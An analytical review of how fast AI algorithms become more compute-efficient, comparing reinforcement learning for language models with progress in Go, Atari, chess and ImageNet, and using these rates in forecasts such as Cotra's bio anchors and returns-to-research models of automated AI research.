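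Most other choices, such as how to average the loss or rescale the rewards, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling, and the gains were often modest. Switching the finished recipe back to the older loss function lowered *B* from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, the older function would need 1.16 times as much compute to achieve 90% of the possible gain and 1.36 times as much to achieve 99%. Another improvement reduced GPU idle time, which saves GPU-hours but not necessarily operations.

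The curve differs sharply from that of pre-training. Well past the midpoint, a model with a *B* of 1.92 needs about 1.4 times the compute to halve its distance from the ceiling. At Gundlach and colleagues' exponent, a language model needs about 1,700 times the compute to halve its loss above the floor. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems gets most of its gain quickly and then nearly stops, while pre-training improves slowly over a huge range of compute. These figures compare different measures, a success rate and a loss. New problems or a better starting model could raise the reinforcement learning ceiling, but extra compute alone would not raise it.

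The ceiling can be hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the two were almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they nearly doubled the compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tasks than for mathematics.

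### Savings from better recipes

The largest well-documented saving comes from on-policy distillation, which replaces the single reward with grades from a teacher. The student model writes an attempt, and the teacher, a stronger model, grades every token by how likely it would have been to write that token itself. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reproduces figures from Qwen3's developers, who started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's solutions.

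| Further training | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher with a tenth of the GPU-hours, so the multiplier at equal performance is more than 10. But like other savings from distillation, this is catch-up progress that depends on already having a stronger model.

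*SRPO* (2026) avoids the need for a stronger teacher by having the same model reflect on its attempts and grade them. According to the paper, distillation generally takes 10 to 100 times fewer updates than training with sparse rewards. The computation per update varies by method, so this isn't a compute multiplier. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, conclude that sparse rewards are most useful for models that can discover better behaviour, and that a teacher's token-by-token grades are most useful for compressing that behaviour into another model. The two methods are therefore partly complementary, and the tenfold saving overstates the reduction in computation needed for discovery.

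Starting with a better model also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. The larger model tested by Khatri and colleagues overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Because the larger model was also a different pre-trained model, this saving doesn't count as an improvement in the reinforcement learning method.

### The missing trend

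None of these savings gives a doubling time. The Qwen3 figures for both methods come from the same report, so they don't measure progress over time. In the 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that developers publish too little about their post-training compute to work out a reliable trend. The only yearly rate Ho found for post-training was an informal estimate from Anthropic of a threefold gain, which would imply a doubling time of 7.6 months, but Anthropic gave no reasoning for it. The survey also lists a 2023 study that credits individual post-training techniques with gains of 5 to 30 times, but this range doesn't show how quickly efficiency improved.

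The later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in October 2026, don't fill this gap because they used one algorithm throughout and varied the model and the training problems.

The closest thing to a trend comes from Khatri and colleagues, who trained the same model with several published recipes, from DeepSeek's version of GRPO (January 2025) to their own (October 2025). Their curves can be used to estimate how much compute each recipe needed to reach a given success rate. Epoch AI notes that the newest curve rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, but this doesn't amount to a compute multiplier of two. Above GRPO's ceiling there is no finite multiplier, because no amount of compute would get GRPO there. The DeepSeek recipe also became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Even a good multiplier would cover only nine months of work on one kind of problem, which is a short record,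 much like the one for Go.

### A new game or more pre-training

So far, progress in reinforcement learning of language models looks more like progress on a new game. Developers began with simple methods and generous budgets, and some of the early gains came from one-time fixes, such as correcting the mismatched rounding. The learning curves also flatten within a modest range of compute, as a Hex program's does near perfect play. Fast gains in 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that progress will continue at that rate.

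The resemblance is mostly in the timing, because the techniques are quite different. According to Millidge, replay of old experience and learned estimates of future reward, both standard in game-playing agents, have worked poorly for language models. BBF reused each step of an Atari game about 256 times, while the ScaleRL recipe lets the model generating attempts lag at most eight updates behind the model being trained. Millidge suggests that reusing old data helps an agent that knows almost nothing but damages a finely tuned model.

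Reinforcement learning of language models also depends on pre-training, which AlphaZero's self-play did not use. A better pre-trained model can start with a higher success rate, achieve a higher maximum score and need less reinforcement learning to reach a given score. Part of any future gain in the reinforcement learning stage will therefore come from progress in supervised learning, and a study that compares complete systems would have trouble separating that part from progress in reinforcement learning itself.

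## Whether game progress can guide forecasts of general AI efficiency

Forecasters want a rate of algorithmic progress for general AI, but the direct evidence is poor. Anson Ho's best guess for language models ranges from twofold to fiftyfold a year. Many have therefore borrowed evidence from fields with better data, including games. Some extend a past doubling time into the future. Others estimate how much extra research each doubling required, to predict what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves.

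### Cotra's 2020 assumption

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, mostly from comparisons with brains and evolution, and then projected how rising spending, falling chip prices and better algorithms would make the training affordable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach back to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing speed to predict human-level AI in 2010.

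Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the biological comparison. People often summarise this as efficiency doubling every 2.5 years. Her main evidence pointed to faster progress, with doubling times of 16 months for ImageNet and 13 months for mixed-integer solvers. Her evidence also included Paul Christiano's reading of Grace's survey, which put the range at 13 to 36 months.

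Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's reasons for choosing a slower rate. Many researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark like ImageNet, but nobody could tune a transformative system that did not exist yet. Improvements would have to carry over from work on other tasks. Such a system might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Cotra added that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

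Cotra's assumed rate of 30% a year now looks too slow, although both reasons for it were sensible. Astral Codex Ten puts progress at 200% a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold yearly gain for language models. That estimate is uncertain, and progress at a fixed small scale was slower. The table compounds each rate from 2020 to 2025.

| Basis | Doubling time (months) | Gain over five years |
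|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 30 | 4 times |
| ImageNet | 16 | 13 times |
| Atari, in frames | 11 | 44 times |
| Go | 4 | 33,000 times |
| Language models, usual estimate | 7.6 | 243 times |
| Language models, fixed small scale | 18 | 10 times |

If the usual estimate for language models is right, Atari would have given the best of the four forecasts, although its figure measures frames and Dorner did not publish it until 2021. If the fixed-scale estimate is the better target, ImageNet would have given a nearly correct forecast, and Cotra's forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5. In either case, Go would have given a forecast at least 130 times too high.

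Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy threshold to reach, since progress looks faster at hard ones. This explains only part of the error. Even if Cotra had used the ImageNet rate unchanged, she would have been well below the usual estimate. In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten defends her choice of evidence on the grounds that Hernandez and Brown's was the only study of its kind at the time. Grace's survey existed, but it mostly predated deep learning.

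In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The first reasons she listed were that she had come to think automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that it might take less training than automating all of science. These reasons had little to do with the rate of algorithmic progress.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which added AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of 2043 but assumed similarly slow algorithmic progress. John Crox updated the model in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, Epoch AI's figures moved the forecast to 2030, but in Crox's own calculation they moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a higher estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate.

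### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

An earlier argument about games concerned how AI would develop rather than how fast. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated since 2008 whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky thought a few good design ideas might be enough. Hanson expected powerful AI to need many tools and a lot of accumulated knowledge, which companies would develop separately and share or trade.

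Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, as evidence for his side of the debate. One fairly simple network had surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge after days of self-play, without learning from human games, and DeepMind had not needed to trade parts with other companies. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was a valuable addition to the many simple tools in computer science that already outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. But he argued that most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was close to being the last tool that general AI would need.

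Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson was estimating a doubling time, and AlphaGo Zero's few days of training are a poor basis for one because they reflect how much hardware DeepMind used. AlphaZero soon matched the program with an eighth of the compute. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength with few ideas, as Yudkowsky stressed, but KataGo's later 50-fold reduction in compute came from a collection of techniques, several of them useless outside Go. KataGo's progress seems closer to Hanson's view of how software improves.

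Progress in general AI hasn't settled the dispute either. Language models use one general design for a huge range of tasks, which supports Yudkowsky's position on simplicity. However, Astral Codex Ten attributes the improvement since 2020 largely to giant data centres, and finds that progress has been smooth enough to measure in effective compute. If one new idea had produced a sudden lead, progress would not have been this smooth.

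### Chess as one case on a spectrum

Christiano defended a more modest use of games. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he offered prizes for chess experiments but conceded that chess wasn't the most relevant field for future AI. He chose it for its long history and consistent measure of performance. He wanted to know how much AI would improve if AI research expanded enormously, for example because AI systems were doing it. This required knowing how much effort earlier improvements had taken, so he also offered money for estimates of total investment in chess programming.

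One commenter objected that chess is an unusual case because it improved through a slow accumulation of small tricks. In some other fields, a single paper has cut the compute requirement by 20 orders of magnitude, and in others nearly all progress has come from hardware. The possible comparisons for future AI therefore range from almost pure software progress to almost pure hardware progress. The commenter argued that the chess result is useless unless someone can show where AI belongs in that range.

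Christiano accepted the spectrum but thought he could roughly place AI on it. He expected AI that helps with research to resemble chess, logic solvers, image classification and factoring more than multiplication. He knew of very few enormous breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about, and pointed out that machine learning also improves through many small tricks. He argued more broadly that someone who studies several fields will usually predict a new one better than someone who rejects each of them as too different.

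This is a good argument for collecting more cases, but it doesn't justify taking a rate from any one of them. Progress can even have different causes in different cases. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* raises the possibility that hardware drove most progress in chess and Go, while algorithms will drive most progress in general AI. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) offers some support for the part about chess and Go. It attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration to computing power. But three of those five fields aren't games, so heavy dependence on hardware isn't unique to games.

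Another commenter objected that most of KataGo's advantage over older Go programs came from training neural networks, which the old hardware could not have done. KataGo can play at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering only one continuation per move, and older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. Christiano replied that improvements to neural networks and to older software were probably still related. If doubling research doubled performance in several fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks.

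### The returns-to-research model

Economists have a standard way to describe the relationship Christiano had in mind. The model comes from Charles Jones, who used it to explain productivity growth. If *A* is efficiency and *E* is research effort, then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the speed, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.

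The returns to research effort are $r = \lambda/\beta$. Suppose effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, at rates $g_E$ and $g_A$. The left side is then constant, so the two terms on the right must cancel, which requires $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$. Hence $r = g_A/g_E$. If $r$ is 2, each doubling of research effort brings two doublings of efficiency.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling their efficiency allows twice as many to run. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, and the equation becomes

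$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, λ is larger than β, so this factor is less than 1 and the growth rate rises with every improvement. If *r* is below 1, research still improves the AI systems that do it, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the difference with made-up numbers. The first doubling of efficiency takes two months, and each doubling allows twice as many AI researchers to run. If every doubling requires three times as much work as the one before, the second takes three months and the third takes four and a half. If every doubling requires only 1.5 times as much work, the second takes a month and a half, and an infinite series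 of doublings would take eight months in total. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, but possibly only after a very large gain.

### Estimates for chess, images and Atari

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for several kinds of software. The table shows the three most relevant here. The ranges for images and Atari run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Field | What becomes cheaper | Measure of effort | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
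|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | search compute | tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Image classification | training compute | authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Atari | frames | authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |

All three estimates are compatible with automated research either speeding up or slowing down. The point estimates suggest that it would slow down if it resembled work on Stockfish and speed up if it resembled work on Atari. If the error in the Stockfish estimate is roughly normal, there is about a 12% chance that the true *r* for Stockfish is above 1.

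The Stockfish estimate also depends on how Elo is converted to compute, because *r* is proportional to the number of efficiency doublings that a given Elo gain represents. The estimate uses 99 Elo per doubling, but this figure is disputed. At the common rule of thumb of 70, *r* would be about 1.17, which would reverse the conclusion.

Even if *r* is 0.83, the fitted exponents (0.476 for β and 0.392 for λ) imply that each doubling would take only 6% longer than the one before. Forethought assumes a λ of 1 in its calculations, which would make each doubling take 15% longer with the same *r*. *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply it does so.

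Stockfish has the best data, but its estimate depends on the method. When Erdil and colleagues simply divided the growth in efficiency by the growth in testing, they got 2.4, almost three times their full estimate. They also describe the evidence that testing influenced progress as weaker than they would like. For example, the developers may have run more tests when the engine seemed promising, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

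For Atari, the only measurement of progress is Dorner's 11-month doubling time. Erdil and colleagues combined it with very broad starting assumptions, under which *r* could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.03 to 37. This one data point narrowed the range considerably, but it is not enough to test whether the model fits. The central estimate of 1.58 is also close to the 1.66 obtained by dividing the growth rates, a method that gave a badly wrong estimate for Stockfish.

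The result is sensitive to both the doubling time and the measure of effort. Dorner's doubling time at a harder Atari threshold was 18 months, which would give an *r* of about 1.0 by simple division, with the same growth in the number of authors. The measure of effort is doubtful too, because it counts everyone who published on reinforcement learning, although one company dominated the Atari record. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow and broad measures of effort can grow at very different rates when a field is young.

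The Atari figure also measures the wrong resource for this purpose. In the model of automated research, efficiency matters because it lets more AI researchers run on the same chips. An agent that learns from fewer frames may need just as much compute to run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes the same point about samples and training compute. Stockfish's search compute is used at runtime, so it is the closest match of the three, even though chess may be the least similar to general AI in other ways.

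### Which fields should count

Sources differ on whether to favor data quality or relevance. Epoch AI gives most weight to Stockfish because it has the best data, and concludes that chess provides weak evidence against self-accelerating research. Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models because future AI researchers are likely to be built from them. They list doubling times for Go, Dota and Atari, but Forethought notes that the first two come from rougher analyses over short periods and that Atari measures a different kind of efficiency. Eth and Davidson also consider the *r* estimates for chess and reinforcement learning less relevant than the one for image classification.

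Games contribute little to their estimates of the current rate and of *r*. They put the current doubling time at about six months, a compromise between eight months for training language models and about four months for running them. The eight-month figure leaves out post-training, and the four-month figure includes gains from cheaper hardware. Their first guess for *r* is 1 to 4, which is higher than most of the individual estimates because they add allowances for post-training and for new capabilities, each of which they think could double the figure.

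Eth and Davidson lower their guess for *r* to a range of 0.5 to 2, mainly because research needs compute for experiments as well as people. Past efficiency gains came as researchers' compute grew, so some of the gains credited to extra people may have come from extra compute.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated how large the effect could be. They treated research input as a combination of labour and experimental compute, and gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of AI companies' research costs. If compute stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research input by only 26%, and research would accelerate itself only if *r* were above 3 instead of 1. The central estimates for Stockfish, images and Atari are all below 3, though the top of the Atari range is above it. If labour cannot substitute for experiments at all, no value of *r* would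 be high enough.

Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before starting, and stop runs as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This last reply is weaker for scale-dependent improvements, which small experiments can easily miss.

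Game data cannot resolve this disagreement. Effort on Stockfish is measured in tests, each consisting of many games played on donated computers, so it is closer to a measure of experimental compute than to a count of researchers. An *r* of 0.83 indicates how much developers gained from running more experiments, not how much they would have gained from more ideas with the same number of tests. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring this directly, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm.

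### The case for and against games

Games are attractive for forecasting because researchers can measure progress in them cleanly. The rules determine who won, old programs still run, and a new version can play an old one at any speed. Language model benchmarks measure progress less cleanly because developers can train on similar questions and the tests soon become too easy. Chess also has a long and fairly steady record. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the top rating on a Swedish list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress.

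Most of these advantages apply to chess engines, and the long chess record mostly describes hand-designed search, not reinforcement learning. The records for Atari and Go offer more evidence about how agents learn from rewards, but they are much shorter, and neither has a good measure of the effort behind it.

The strongest reason to doubt that game progress can guide forecasts of general AI efficiency is that games come with exact simulators that take little compute to run. An Atari agent can practise for decades of game time and start again at any time. An AI system learning to manage a building project or run a laboratory can't, so the gains that matter there may come from needing less of the experience that no simulator can supply. Dorner's robot benchmarks don't help much, because those robots are simulated too. This objection is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer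 can generate attempts and check them with little compute.

Games also have the advantage of clear rewards. Answer checkers for language models are less reliable than the rules of Go, and many useful tasks have no checker at all. Progress in learning from a perfect signal may not carry over to learning from a poor one. Reinforcement learning of language models on checkable problems lies between these two cases, so it is a better reference class than Go for forecasting the next few years, but it has no long-run rate of progress to extrapolate from.

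Cotra's concern that progress may be slower in general systems than on narrow tasks applies to games even more than to ImageNet, because a Go program only has to play Go. But the usual estimates for language models since then are faster than ImageNet's, so narrowness cannot be the only important difference. Growing compute budgets and better data, neither of which a frozen benchmark captures well, seem to have sped up progress in general systems. It would therefore be a mistake to lower a rate measured in games for narrowness alone.

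Researchers also publish rates of progress mainly for games where programs succeeded. Looking at many fields, as Christiano advises, reduces this bias only if the sample includes fields where progress was disappointing, as Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithm families did.

### A three-year forecast

The table uses three published doubling times to estimate how much less training compute would be needed in three years to match a system that exists today. The reduction factor is $2^{36/T}$, where *T* is the doubling time in months.

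| Doubling time | Source | Gain over three years | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Go | 512 times | early savings after one laboratory's first success |
| 11 months | Atari | 10 times | frames needed to match an old score on a popular benchmark |
| 16 months | ImageNet | 5 times | training compute needed to match a modest accuracy that many groups can reach |

The 512-fold figure assumes that a rate observed for at most a year continues for three. A forecaster could reasonably use Go's eightfold gain for the first year and a slower rate afterwards. Using ImageNet's rate for the other two years gives a total gain of about 23-fold. Faster progress is possible on a narrow target, as the NanoGPT contest showed, but even there training speed only about doubled between February 2025 and May 2026.

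The tenfold figure looks like a reasonable middle estimate for general AI, but the Atari rate isn't good evidence for it because it is measured in frames instead of compute. Atari efficiency measured in training compute has a rough doubling time of 12 months, which would give an eightfold gain. That estimate is more relevant, although it relies on a single pair of agents and a cautious assumption about later progress.

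ImageNet's fivefold gain is the best supported of the three, because it measures the right resource over seven years and many groups contributed. It is a cautious estimate for a fixed and fairly easy target, but it could be much too low for frontier language models. Direct estimates of the three-year gain for language models are about 4-fold at a fixed small scale, 20-fold at the 8.4-month doubling time, and 1,000-fold if Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year is right. Language models are therefore a better basis for forecasting a gain of several hundredfold, because such a rate has at least some direct support there.

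The purpose of the forecast can matter as much as the field. Suppose a safety rule covers only training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a worrying capability currently takes 10²⁶. The compute needed would fall to the limit after 13 months at Go's rate of progress, three years at Atari's and almost four and a half years at ImageNet's. But the rule fails as soon as one efficient developer can train the capability within the limit, so the relevant measure is catch-up progress. At Scher's estimates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, that would take only seven to ten months, which is sooner than even Go's rate implies.
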